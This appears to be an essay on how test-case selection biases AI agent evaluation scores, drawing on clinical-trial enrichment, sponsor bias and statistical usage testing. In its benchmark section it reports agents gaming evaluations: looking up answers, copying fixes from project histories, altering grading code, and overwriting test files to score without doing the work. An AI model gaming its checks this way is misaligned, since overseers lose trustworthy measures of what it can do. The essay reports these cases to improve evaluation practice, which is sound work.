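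The best evidence of OpenAI's good faith is that it told people to stop using the benchmark, when it could have deleted the 82 faulty tasks and announced higher scores. For example, a model that passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the faulty ones, would then have passed 369 of 418, raising its score from 80% to 88%. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the replacement benchmark too, by which time the top score there had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

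These are good reasons to review failures first and fix the problems found, but they don't justify treating the resulting score as accurate. That would require knowing how many of the passes are wrong.

### How common wrongful passes are

Zhu and colleagues looked for wrongful passes in ten popular agent benchmarks and found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because those tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The do-nothing agent scored higher than one built on GPT-4o.

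Other benchmarks had faults of a similar size. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test data varied too little. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the files that contained the tests, though this doesn't mean that any agent had earned its published score that way.

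Graders can also make scores far too low. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, includes tasks on live websites. The sites had changed since its designers wrote the tasks, and 13 of 46 tasks in one section no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points. Nobody could tell in advance whether a given benchmark's scores are too high or too low, so a review that checks only failures or only passes can't settle it.

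Kirgis and colleagues list both kinds of error in their survey of what people have found by reading agents' *logs*, or step-by-step records. Agents have looked up a web research test's answers on a public site, copied fixes from a project's later history, and altered the code that was grading them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

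In their own case study, however, they looked for errors only in failed attempts. They wanted to know whether τ-bench's airline tasks understate what agents can do. They started from tasks that agents almost never passed, had language models judge failed attempts against a written procedure, and checked the results by hand. The procedure's first step sets aside any attempt that the benchmark marked as a pass. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks and excluded those tasks. This raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, counting a task as solved only if the model solved it in all five attempts.

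The procedure could not have detected the free passes that Zhu and colleagues found in the same benchmark, so the new average still includes any that remain among the other 25 tasks. People who know the benchmark well also disagree about which tasks to exclude. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, and only 20 of those are among the 25 excluded here. The two lists therefore differ on nine tasks, or 18% of the benchmark. A builder who favoured one agent could settle all nine in that agent's favour and defend each decision.

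Even an audit that doesn't use agents' results can give more weight to wrongful failures than to wrongful passes because of how it defines a serious fault. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built a system that examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, in most cases without access to any agent's attempt. It could flag a lenient test, but it reserved its highest severity rating for faults that make a task unsolvable, and 25.7% of tasks received that rating. Excluding problem tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

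An audit of Terminal-Bench 2 with a different aim found different faults. The critic who later examined SWE-Bench Pro had Claude rate how thoroughly each task's tests checked the work, and published the results in *Every benchmark is broken*. Claude gave 15 tasks a poor rating. The critic rejected two of those ratings and lacked the expertise to judge three. In the worst-rated task, the agent is supposed to recover lost changes to a website and merge them back in, but it could pass by copying finished versions of the files from a nearby folder. The benchmark's designers missed this even though they had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had set an AI agent to look for ways to cheat.

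SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark here with estimates of both wrongful failures and wrongful passes, so we can roughly check whether repairing only the failures would have helped. If the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are among the 82 faulty ones, the model was wrongly failed on at most 51 tasks. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that wrongful passes add just over six points, or about 31 tasks in 500. Even at 51, wrongful failures outnumber wrongful passes by only 1.6 to one, and repairing only the failures starts to help at two to one. On these figures, the raw score was about four points too low, and repairing only the failures would have left it about six points too high.

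I would not rely much on the exact ratio, because the two estimates come from different models a year apart, and newer models may produce fewer wrong patches. The comparison still suggests that wrongful passes are too common to ignore, even on a benchmark whose builders took unusual care.

### Which mistakes cost more

Whether a builder should worry more about wrongful failures or wrongful passes depends on how it will use the score. Like FigQA, SWE-bench Verified served two purposes. OpenAI created it partly to measure risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, the company tracked whether models could complete software work on their own. For that purpose, the 2024 reviewers were right to focus on overly strict tests, which make a model look safer than it is.

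But developers also routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models. A review that raises the score makes both the risk assessment more cautious and the announcement more flattering, so an outsider can't infer the company's motive from the direction of the correction.

Companies may not rely on the scores they publish. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One thought companies often publicise such benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Those in industry said that their own safety decisions drew on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than on published benchmarks. Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but if it is common, safety decisions depend mainly on results that outsiders can't check.

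If the refund shop has time to check only the passes or the failures, it should check the passes, because a wrongful pass may put a bad agent in front of customers, while a wrongful failure may delay a good one. But it can check both without reading every case. In the example of 1,000 cases, staff could read all 200 failures and a random 200 of the 800 passes. They would expect to find 10 wrongful passes, which implies about 40 among all 800. Subtracting those 40 from the repaired score of 84% brings it back to 80%, with a standard error of about one point. This takes twice as much reading as checking only the failures, and it works best if the staff don't know which cases the agent passed.

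## What do clinical trials show about choosing whom to test?

Drug companies often run trials on patients who are more likely to show that a drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, allows this if the company plans the selection in advance and declares it. The result can be accurate for the chosen patients but overstate the drug's effect on everyone with the disease. In heart medicine, where the evidence is best, selecting patients through a tryout before the trial seems to change the result only slightly. Companies probably distort the evidence more by not publishing trials with unfavorable results.

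### Three ways to choose patients

The FDA calls this kind of selection *enrichment*. Its 2019 guidance for drug companies, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness*, describes three types of enrichment.

One kind of patient selection reduces noise, meaning variation in the results that has nothing to do with the drug. A company testing a blood-pressure drug may enroll only people whose readings stay steady between visits, and may leave out people who are likely to forget their tablets. To check that patients took their tablets, researchers in US Veterans Administration trials of the 1960s and 1970s put riboflavin, a vitamin that makes urine fluoresce, into placebo tablets and admitted only patients whose urine fluoresced at two visits in a row.

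The FDA generally accepts these methods, but warns that some leave too little information about the elderly and people with several illnesses. It does not accept removing patients who take their pills unreliably after the trial has begun. People who take their pills reliably tend to have different outcomes even when the pills are placebos, so removing the others would make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. The refund shop would make a similar mistake if it waited for the agent's results before deciding which messages were too garbled to count.

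A second kind of enrichment selects patients at high risk. A drug that halves the death rate might cut deaths from 10% to 5% among very ill patients and from 1% to 0.5% among healthier ones. The relative benefit is the same, but the first group has ten times as many deaths to prevent, so a much smaller trial can detect the difference. In an early trial of enalapril for severe heart failure, 44% of the patients on placebo died within six months, and 253 patients were enough to show that the drug saved lives. Later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000.

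The third kind selects patients who are likely to respond to the drug. Trastuzumab attaches to HER2, a protein that about 25% of breast cancers produce in excess. Its developers tested it on patients with those cancers, and it lengthened median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that the gain would have been less than two months among all patients with advanced breast cancer. The agency adds that approval might then have been hard to justify, because the drug can also damage the heart. The choice of patients may therefore have decided whether the drug reached the market. It was a good choice because doctors can test a tumour for HER2 before they prescribe.

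### A true result that overstates the benefit

Suppose 20% of people with some disease recover without treatment. A new drug raises the chance of recovery to 60% for the quarter of patients who carry a marker in their blood, and does nothing for the rest. A trial that admits only carriers will show recovery rates of about 60% on the drug and 20% on placebo, an effect of 40 percentage points, which is correct for carriers.

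The effect in all patients is a weighted average:

effect in everyone = (share chosen × effect in the chosen) + (share left out × effect in the rest)

The average effect across all patients is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 0 = 10 points. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 30% would recover instead of 20%, so applying the trial's 40-point figure to all patients would overstate the benefit fourfold. If the drug worked half as well in non-carriers as in carriers, the average effect would be 25 points, and the trial's figure would be 1.6 times too high.

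On the same figures, enrichment lets companies run smaller trials, which is why they like it. If the effect is n times smaller, a trial needs roughly n² times as many patients. When the average effect across all patients is a quarter of the effect in carriers, an unselected trial needs about 16 times as many patients as a trial of carriers alone. When non-carriers respond half as well as carriers, it needs 2.6 times as many.

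The FDA asks companies to consider whether doctors could select patients the same way in practice, and whether the drug might help people the trial left out. Doctors can select patients by a blood marker because they can check for it before prescribing the drug. If a company instead gives patients the drug and keeps those who improve, its trial can show that the drug works for some people, but doctors can't tell in advance whether a new patient is one of them.

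### Trying patients out before the trial

A *run-in* is a period of a few weeks before the main trial when everyone enrolled takes the same treatment, either a placebo or the drug itself. Staff count the leftover tablets, ask about side effects or measure whether each patient has improved. They drop anyone who falls short of a set standard, such as taking at least 80% of the tablets. They then randomly assign the remaining patients to the drug or the comparison treatment.

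A placebo run-in can remove people who take tablets irregularly and people who get better without the drug. A run-in on the drug itself selects much more strongly, because it can also remove people whom the drug harms or fails to help. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) describes a trial of tacrine for Alzheimer's disease in which 632 patients entered a six-week trial phase. Only the 215 (34%) who improved on tacrine went on to the main comparison.

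Rothwell also describes two trials of the heart-failure drug carvedilol in which the run-ins removed 6% and 9% of eligible patients, mainly because of worsening heart failure and other adverse events, some of them fatal. Complications were then much rarer in the main trials. The FDA regards the measured benefits as valid for the patients studied, but says the results made carvedilol seem easier to tolerate than it would be for people starting treatment.

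People who fail a run-in differ systematically from those who pass. Rees, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized controlled trials*, studied a run-in of about three months for a trial of calcium and vitamin D. Of 2,573 people who were medically eligible, 12% failed, two-thirds of them because they took too few tablets. Among men, 29% of those who had not finished high school failed, compared with about 10% of the rest. The share of men who failed also ranged from 2% at one clinic to 24% at another, although every clinic had the same rules. Differences in the clinics' patients and in how staff worked may each explain part of that range. A shop with several support teams could see similar variation between teams if each decided for itself which requests were "ambiguous".

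*Randomised withdrawal* selects patients in a different way, by starting with people who already seem to benefit:

1. Patients take the drug, and they and their doctors know it.
2. Doctors pick out the patients who appear to be doing well.
3. They randomly assign these patients to stay on the drug or to switch to a placebo, without telling them which.
4. They compare how many in each group get worse.

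The FDA gives the example of a trial of nifedipine, a treatment for chest pain caused by spasms in the heart's arteries. All 28 patients were already taking the drug. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave the trial early, but none of the 13 who stayed on nifedipine did. This design keeps the time on placebo short and can give a clear answer even in a very small trial.

A trial that compares only patients who had already improved on a drug can't show how many new patients the drug would help. A shop that surveys only customers who keep using its agent has the same gap in its evidence, because customers the agent didn't help may have stopped using it.

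### How much run-ins change the result

Two trials of aspirin in doctors are the best-known example. In the US Physicians' Health Study, an 18-week run-in removed about a third of the volunteers, and those who remained had about 90% adherence over five years. Aspirin reduced heart attacks by 44%. In the British trial, which had no run-in, the reduction was 3%.

But the trials differed in other ways. The American trial tested 325 mg of aspirin every other day against a placebo, while the British trial tested 500 mg every day without a placebo. The British trial was much smaller, with about 5,000 doctors compared with 22,000, so its estimate was far less certain.

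A rough calculation shows that the run-in can't explain most of the gap. Suppose the American doctors who failed the run-in would have taken no aspirin at all in the trial. Including them would have lowered the reduction in heart attacks from 44% to about 29% if their risk was the same as the other doctors', and to about 22% if it was twice as high. Both figures are still well above 3%, so the rest of the gap must come from the other differences or from chance.

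A pilot trial of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, in older people allowed a more direct check. It had a placebo run-in but kept the people who did not take their tablets reliably. Researchers analysed the results with and without these people and found that excluding them made little difference.

The largest comparison is a meta-analysis by Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*. It pooled the results of 66 trials with run-ins and 111 without, covering 668,901 patients. All the trials tested drugs to prevent heart disease and strokes. The researchers matched each run-in trial with others of the same class of drug in similar patients. The drugs cut the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event by 17% in trials with run-ins and by 12% in trials without.

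That difference could be due to chance. The researchers divided the relative risk in the run-in trials by the relative risk in the other trials, where relative risk is the risk on the drug divided by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 therefore means a larger apparent benefit in the run-in trials. The ratio was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.01. An unplanned analysis gave a ratio of 0.94, with the upper end of the interval just below 1, but the result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and trial size.

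This is good evidence against a large distortion, but it doesn't show that run-ins have no effect. The typical run-in in these trials excluded only 12% to 14% of patients. If those patients would have gained nothing from the drug, including them would have reduced a 17% benefit to about 15%. The ratio would then be about 0.98, well inside the interval, so the meta-analysis was too imprecise to detect the expected distortion. Tacrine's run-in, by contrast, removed two-thirds of the patients. If they would have gained nothing, the benefit across all patients would be about a third of the benefit in the main trial.

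Murphy and colleagues also chose drugs that earlier reviews had found effective, so their result may not apply to a drug whose benefit is in doubt. They contrast their small difference with a corresponding figure of 30%, found earlier for trials that stopped early because the drug seemed to be working. This fits the refund shop arithmetic, in which stopping at a convenient moment did great damage when samples were small.

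Trial reports often leave out what readers need to judge a run-in. Only 58% of the run-in trials in the meta-analysis reported how many patients they had excluded, and 45% gave the individual reasons. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 more recent run-ins that selected patients partly by how well they took their medicine. In the 15 that reported exclusions, 29.3% of participants did not qualify for the main trial. None of the 34 published data on how well participants had taken their medicine.

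The same team then surveyed 49 specialists and drew up recommendations. *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2026) advises trial teams to set in advance a measurable standard for passing the run-in, and not to leave the decision to investigators. Teams should also report how many people they excluded, why, and whether those people differed from the rest. The refund shop could follow this advice in an afternoon, because it already has the messages it left out.

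### Selection before the entry rules

Even a full list of a trial's exclusions can miss most of the patient selection. Rothwell gives the hypothetical example of a blood-pressure drug trial in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics. Only one of the hospital's ten relevant doctors is taking part, and this doctor mainly sees young patients whose blood pressure has resisted treatment. The potential recruits are therefore very unlike the local population even before anyone applies the trial's entry rules.

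Trial reports rarely describe these earlier stages. The refund shop's telephone complaints are stored in another system, so all 1,000 requests came from its website chat. The shop could likewise publish an exact account of the 120 garbled messages it removed and never mention this.

Selected patients can differ from others in ways that their recorded characteristics don't show. Rothwell compares two trials of warfarin, a blood thinner, for preventing strokes. One enrolled people with an irregular heartbeat and the other enrolled people without one, but the patients' recorded characteristics were otherwise fairly similar. Even after adjustment for the recorded differences, the risk of bleeding inside the skull was 19 times higher in one trial than in the other. Rothwell concludes that how patients came to be in a trial is often more informative than a table of their characteristics. Similarly,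 a test set could match the shop's traffic in topic, length and language but still be easier or harder than that traffic for a reason nobody recorded.

Trial organizers also choose who delivers the treatment. One trial of surgery on the neck arteries accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records and at first turned away 40% of applicants. In reports that other surgeons published over the next five years, the death rate from the operation was eight times as high as in the trial. Similarly, an AI agent can perform better in a test when the vendor's own engineers run it than it would with its usual operators.

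Clinical trials can enroll a broad range of patients. GISSI-1, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, enrolled 90% of the patients who reached hospital within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason to avoid the drug.

### Why the sponsor's drug usually wins

A company that pays for a drug trial wants its drug to do well, just as the builder of an agent wants the agent to do well. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two doctors read the summaries of 30 company-funded trials and judged which drug did better. The drugs' names were replaced with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses were removed, so that the doctors would not know which company made which drug. The sponsor's drug did better in 27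 of the 30 trials (90%). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions, depending on which manufacturer had paid.

Heres and colleagues then looked for choices that could have produced this pattern. Some concerned the dose of the rival drug. Several trials allowed up to 12 mg a day of risperidone, although studies had found that 4–8 mg worked as well with fewer side effects. Others capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

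Trial designers also chose which patients to enroll. Risperidone had been on sale for years when newer drugs arrived, so a trial comparing a newer drug with risperidone could include people whom risperidone had already failed to help. Reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded such people.

A company can make the same selection openly. Clozapine, an older antipsychotic, causes a potentially fatal blood disorder in more than 1% of patients, so its maker had to show a clear advantage over safer drugs. The maker tested it on hospital patients whom other antipsychotics had not helped, and 71% improved on clozapine compared with 37% on the alternative. The FDA approved clozapine for patients who do not respond to other antipsychotics. The agency cautions that better results in such patients do not establish that a drug is better for patients in general. If some of the risperidone trials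 did include many people whom risperidone had failed, their conclusions about patients in general were based on a selected group.

Heres and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, since there is no proof that these choices changed any result. Counting wins also can't distinguish biased trials from sensible investment, because a company may be paying for trials of drugs that really are better.

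In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) addressed that objection by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

The full analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its own manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in their trial. The effect for antipsychotics alone was smaller, at 0.09, and chance could explain it. Oostrom's data are therefore stronger evidence for a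 general sponsorship effect than for the particular pattern that Heres and colleagues reported.

Oostrom then tested whether the effect arose because sponsors design their trials differently or enrol different patients. Adjusting for the trial's length, size and dose, and for the patients' age, sex, initial severity and drop-out rate, reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. In a separate calculation, the advantage that sponsors could be expected to gain from such choices accounted for about 4% of the effect. The confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these choices could still matter a good deal. The data also included no measure of patients' willingness to take their tablets, which many run-ins select for.

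The other explanation is that sponsors leave disappointing trials unpublished, and Oostrom finds that this accounts for most of the gap. Company-funded trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, but there was no clear link between publication and the results of drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.

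Many more trials are missing from Oostrom's data, which contained results for only 23%, or about one in four, of the 163 antidepressant trials that researchers publicly registered between 2006 and 2010. If each unpublished trial in the data represents four like it, the reduction is about 50%. If four trials took place for every trial in the whole dataset, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90%. Unlike the 20% figure, which comes from results Oostrom could see, these higher estimates depend on how closely the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones in the data.

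A product team that runs several test sets and reports only the best result is doing the equivalent of hiding trials. A drug company can describe every patient in a published trial accurately and still mislead readers who don't know about its unpublished trials.

Oostrom examines one remedy, *preregistration*, which for drug trials means entering them in a public register before any patient enrols. Leading medical journals began to require it in 2005. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It was 0.19 in unregistered trials and roughly zero in registered ones, though this second comparison is less certain because only 12% of the trials were registered. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results, so Oostrom can't say how much of the improvement came from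 registration.

### What carries over to agents

Testers who disclose how they selected a group can make a claim about that group. The FDA wants the trial plan, the final report and the drug's label to describe any enrichment. For example, if only half of the patients screened passed an entry test, the report should include that fact and discuss what result to expect in everyone. The refund shop could honestly report that its agent handled 86.4% of clear refund requests correctly, and that staff had set aside 12% of all requests as too garbled to judge. If it reported only that the agent handles 86.4% of refund requests correctly, it would be making a claim about all requests based on evidence from the clear ones.

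The narrower claim is useful to managers only if the live system selects requests in the same way. If the shop had picked requests by trying the agent on them and keeping those it handled well, the shop would have no way to recognise such requests when they arrive.

Clinical trials have a protection that an agent's pass rate lacks. A trial selects its patients before dividing them at random, so both groups have been through the same selection. If the trial picks people who would have recovered anyway, recovery rates rise in both groups, and the difference between them need not grow. When an agent's builder picks easy cases, the score rises by the full effect of that selection. The shop's cleaning removed 12% of requests, about the same share as a typical run-in removed in the heart trials, and this raised the score by 6.4 points, taking it past the pass mark.

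The shop could get some of this protection by having human staff answer the same past requests. Suppose the results are these:

| | Ordinary requests (80% of traffic) | Unusual requests (20%) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Staff | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Agent's shortfall | 5 points | 30 points | 10 points |

A test with only ordinary requests gives the agent a pass rate of 90% when its true rate is 80%, an overstatement of 10 points. It understates the agent's shortfall against staff by only 5 points, because staff also do better on ordinary requests. The remaining error arises because unusual requests lower the agent's pass rate more than the staff's.

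A control group can expose a harmful treatment even when patients are chosen in a way that strongly favours it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. Researchers first tried the drugs on patients and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 70%. They then randomly assigned these patients to drug or placebo, and the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Without the placebo group, the researchers could have attributed many of those deaths to the original heart attacks. An approval test made up of requests that the agent had already handled well would have no control group, and the agent would score close to 100%.

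Builders also need a control group when they test repairs. A trial of captopril, a blood-pressure drug, enrolled patients whose pressure had stayed high on a combination of three other drugs. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to captopril and kept the rest on the same three drugs. About 25% of the patients who stayed on the three drugs now responded to them. If the trial had switched everyone to a new drug and 25% had responded, the new drug would have seemed to work despite being no better than the old treatment.

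The shop runs the same risk if it collects 100 requests that the agent got wrong, rewrites the agent's instructions and finds that the agent now gets 25 right. The agent might have got some of those right on a second attempt even with the old instructions. Running the old version again on the same 100 requests would show how many. If it also gets about 25 right, the shop has no evidence that the new instructions helped.

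## Does random sampling from production logs remove the bias?

A *production log* is a record of the real requests and actions made while a system was in use. Drawing test cases from it at random prevents anyone from favouring requests the agent handles well, so the draw itself has no selection effect on average. But bias can still enter, because some requests never reach the log and others drop out between the draw and the grading. Several test sets that researchers built from real work in 2026 lost many requests in the process, in some cases because an earlier agent had failed on them.

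### Drawing the sample

For the refund shop, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the period and the unit before anyone sees a result, for example every customer conversation that began in March.
2. List all the eligible conversations, including those that timed out, went to staff or ended when the customer gave up.
3. Have someone other than the builder draw 200 at random, and keep the random seed so that others can repeat the draw.
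4. Record every case that turns out to be unusable, with the reason.
5. Run the agent on the rest and grade the results.

The choice of sampling unit can by itself bias a random sample. A simple refund may take two messages and a dispute ten, so sampling messages instead of conversations would give the dispute five times the chance of selection. Unit counts can also differ widely. For *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 450,766 logged calls to an AI agent's model. After they grouped the calls and removed automatic ones, 110,170 sessions remained.

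The third step would be a change for many companies. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 70.4% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task.

The fourth step lets readers work out how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose 24 of the 200 conversations are too garbled to judge, and the agent passes 152 of the other 176. Its score is 86.4%, the same as after the shop's original cleaning. Its score on all 200 would be 76% if it failed all 24 garbled conversations and 88% if it passed them all. The pass mark of 85% falls between these scores, so the shop can't yet say whether the agent has passed. Replacing the 24 with fresh draws would bring the set back to 200 but not change the bias.

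Random selection from a list that the builder wrote doesn't remove the bias either. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test it on 519 questions written by internal analysts, and a full run takes about three hours. Scores on random samples of 200 questions differed from the full score by 1.79 percentage points on average, and scores on samples of 100 differed by 2.94. Sampling is therefore a good way to save time, but it estimates only the score on the 519 questions. Those questions contain no user data, so even a perfect estimate could differ from the agent's score on the questions users ask.

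Even with a random sample, the score depends partly on chance, both in which requests are drawn and in how the agent performs on a given attempt. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they used. If the shop draws 200 requests at random and tries each once, the ordinary margin of error already includes this variation. For an agent that passes 80% of requests, the margin is about 5.5 points either way. The variation matters more when the shop compares two versions of its agent on the same cases, because a gain of two or three points may come only from rerunning the test.

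### Testing software the way people use it

Software engineers worked out much of this in the 1980s. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a method from IBM in which programmers check their code by mathematical argument instead of running it, and testers then run the program on inputs that represent real use. A program that fails under certain conditions will always fail under them, so the paper bases the failure rate on how people use the program. To certify the program's reliability, testers therefore need a list of the ways people will use it and the probability of each.

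Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, call this *statistical usage testing*. Testers draw cases at random from all possible uses, in proportion to how often they expect each one. To show why the proportions matter, Cobb and Mills use Ed Adams's records of failures in nine IBM products. Faults that would show up no more than about once every 1,580 years of use accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. Faults that would show up at least once every five years accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures.

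From these figures, Cobb and Mills calculate that usage testing lengthens the time between failures about 20 times as effectively as writing tests to cover every path through a program. The calculation assumes that path tests find rare and common faults equally easily, and no experiment compared the two methods directly. It is more certain that the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often users will encounter one.

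At AT&T Bell Labs, John Musa developed a similar idea, the *operational profile*, which lists everything a system does and the probability of each item. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends using it to decide where to focus development effort as well as how to test. In a telephone example from Musa (1999), fax calls make up 15% of use and so get 15% of the test cases. *Cleanroom Software Certification* traces both Musa's work and the IBM method to older industries, which certify products by testing random samples.

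An operational profile sets how many test cases of each type to include, but someone may still have to write each case. A tester could fill the 15% with clean one-page faxes, and the refund shop could meet a quota for disputes by choosing polite ones. The main advantage of a random draw from the log over a profile is that it also selects the individual cases.

### Rare requests and rare disasters

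A random sample contains few examples of anything rare, although rare requests may be the ones that matter most. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, advise giving special attention to functions that are critical but seldom used. The shop can do this by deliberately drawing more of them, provided that it corrects the score afterwards:

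overall pass rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of traffic × pass rate in that group)

Suppose a later version of the refund agent passes 98% of routine requests, which are 95% of the traffic, and 60% of disputes, which are the other 5%. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 disputes. The shop instead draws 150 disputes and 150 routine requests at random. The agent passes 90 of the disputes and 147 of the routine requests, which is 237 out of 300, or 79%. That figure is far too low as an estimate for all traffic, because disputes make up half the test. The weighted estimate is:

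0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.1% + 3.0% = 96.1%

The extra disputes barely reduce the accuracy of the overall estimate. Its standard error is about 1.1 points, much the same as for a simple random sample of 300. For disputes alone, the standard error falls from about 13 points to 4.

The shop should report the results for each group as well as the overall accuracy of 96.1%. Out of 10,000 requests a month, this agent would get 190 of the 9,500 routine requests and 200 of the 500 disputes wrong. Disputes are 5% of the traffic but account for more than half of the errors, and readers can't see that from the overall figure alone.

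Some failures are so serious that the shop wants none, such as sending a refund to the wrong person. Suppose it draws 300 requests at random and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rate of about 1% is still plausible, and at 10,000 requests a month it would mean 100 misdirected refunds. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n random draws without a failure.

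The shop would need about 3,000 draws without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. It will probably find faults this rare sooner by writing questions designed to cause them, but it would have to leave those questions out of the pass rate.

### What drops out of recent test sets

Three recent projects started from requests people had made to working agents. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) used requests that developers at Meta had typed to a coding assistant. Lv and colleagues drew on one organisation's employees and their sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used requests to K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientific work. Lu and colleagues instead asked partner companies what they needed agents to do.

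| Test set | Starting point | Final tasks | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Tens of thousands of code changes | 132 | Requests that needed several messages, led to no accepted change or had no suitable test |
| Lv and colleagues | 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools | 281 | Failed or unclear sessions, some tasks that used private services, matters of taste |
| Brueckner and colleagues | 200 sessions drawn at random from about 18,000 | 178 | Requests that any of nine models refused, and all follow-up messages |
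| Lu and colleagues | Needs described by seven companies | 94 | Work that the companies did not offer or could not separate from a larger job |

Jha and colleagues grade code by running tests on it, as SWE-bench does. To link each request to one correct change, they kept only requests where the developer wrote a single message and the developer's coworkers later approved the resulting code. In these cases, the assistant in use at the time had usually helped to produce acceptable code on the first attempt. The sample therefore leaves out requests where the assistant went wrong and the developer had to explain again or gave up.

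If a new agent struggles with the same requests as the old one, keeping only the requests the old agent got right will raise the new agent's score. Say the refund shop's old agent got 70% of requests right, and the new one gets 90% of those right and 57% of the others. The new agent gets about 80% of all requests right, but it would score 90% on a test made only from the old agent's successes.

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than production traffic. The tasks are still hard, since the best of five models solved 58.2% of them. Another of their filters is better protected against this bias because it uses a language model to classify requests as testable or not from the developer's first message, without access to the code or any result. In a sample of 100 requests, this filter rejected ten that two human reviewers considered testable,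 such as "Can you add some logs", and accepted three that they considered untestable.

Lv and colleagues also removed sessions because of how they ended. At one stage, they cut 6,995 sessions to 5,260 by dropping "failed or unclear sessions without a verifiable final state". The best model solved 65.8% of the final tasks. If it could solve only 40% of the sessions dropped at that stage, including them would lower its rate to about 59%.

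The final tasks still resembled the original sessions in type of task, number of user messages, tools available and number of tool calls. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, all four differences were below 0.05. This is good evidence that the filters did not remove whole kinds of work. But it can't show whether they removed the harder examples of each kind, because a bug fix is the same type of task whether or not the agent succeeded. Rothwell's comparison of the two warfarin trials is a reason not to rely on such checks, since the patients looked similar on paper but had very different risks of bleeding.

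Brueckner and colleagues come closest to the shop's five steps. They drew 200 sessions at random and replayed each user's first message, with its attached files, to nine models. They then dropped the 22 sessions that at least one model had refused, so that every model would have the same tasks. Dropping them is fair for comparing models, but a user whose request is refused still gets no answer. Claude Opus 5 satisfied most of the judges on 75% of the remaining 178 tasks. Its rate on all 200 would have been 67% if it had failed the other 22 and 78% if it had succeeded on them. The range is narrow because only 11% of the sessions were dropped.

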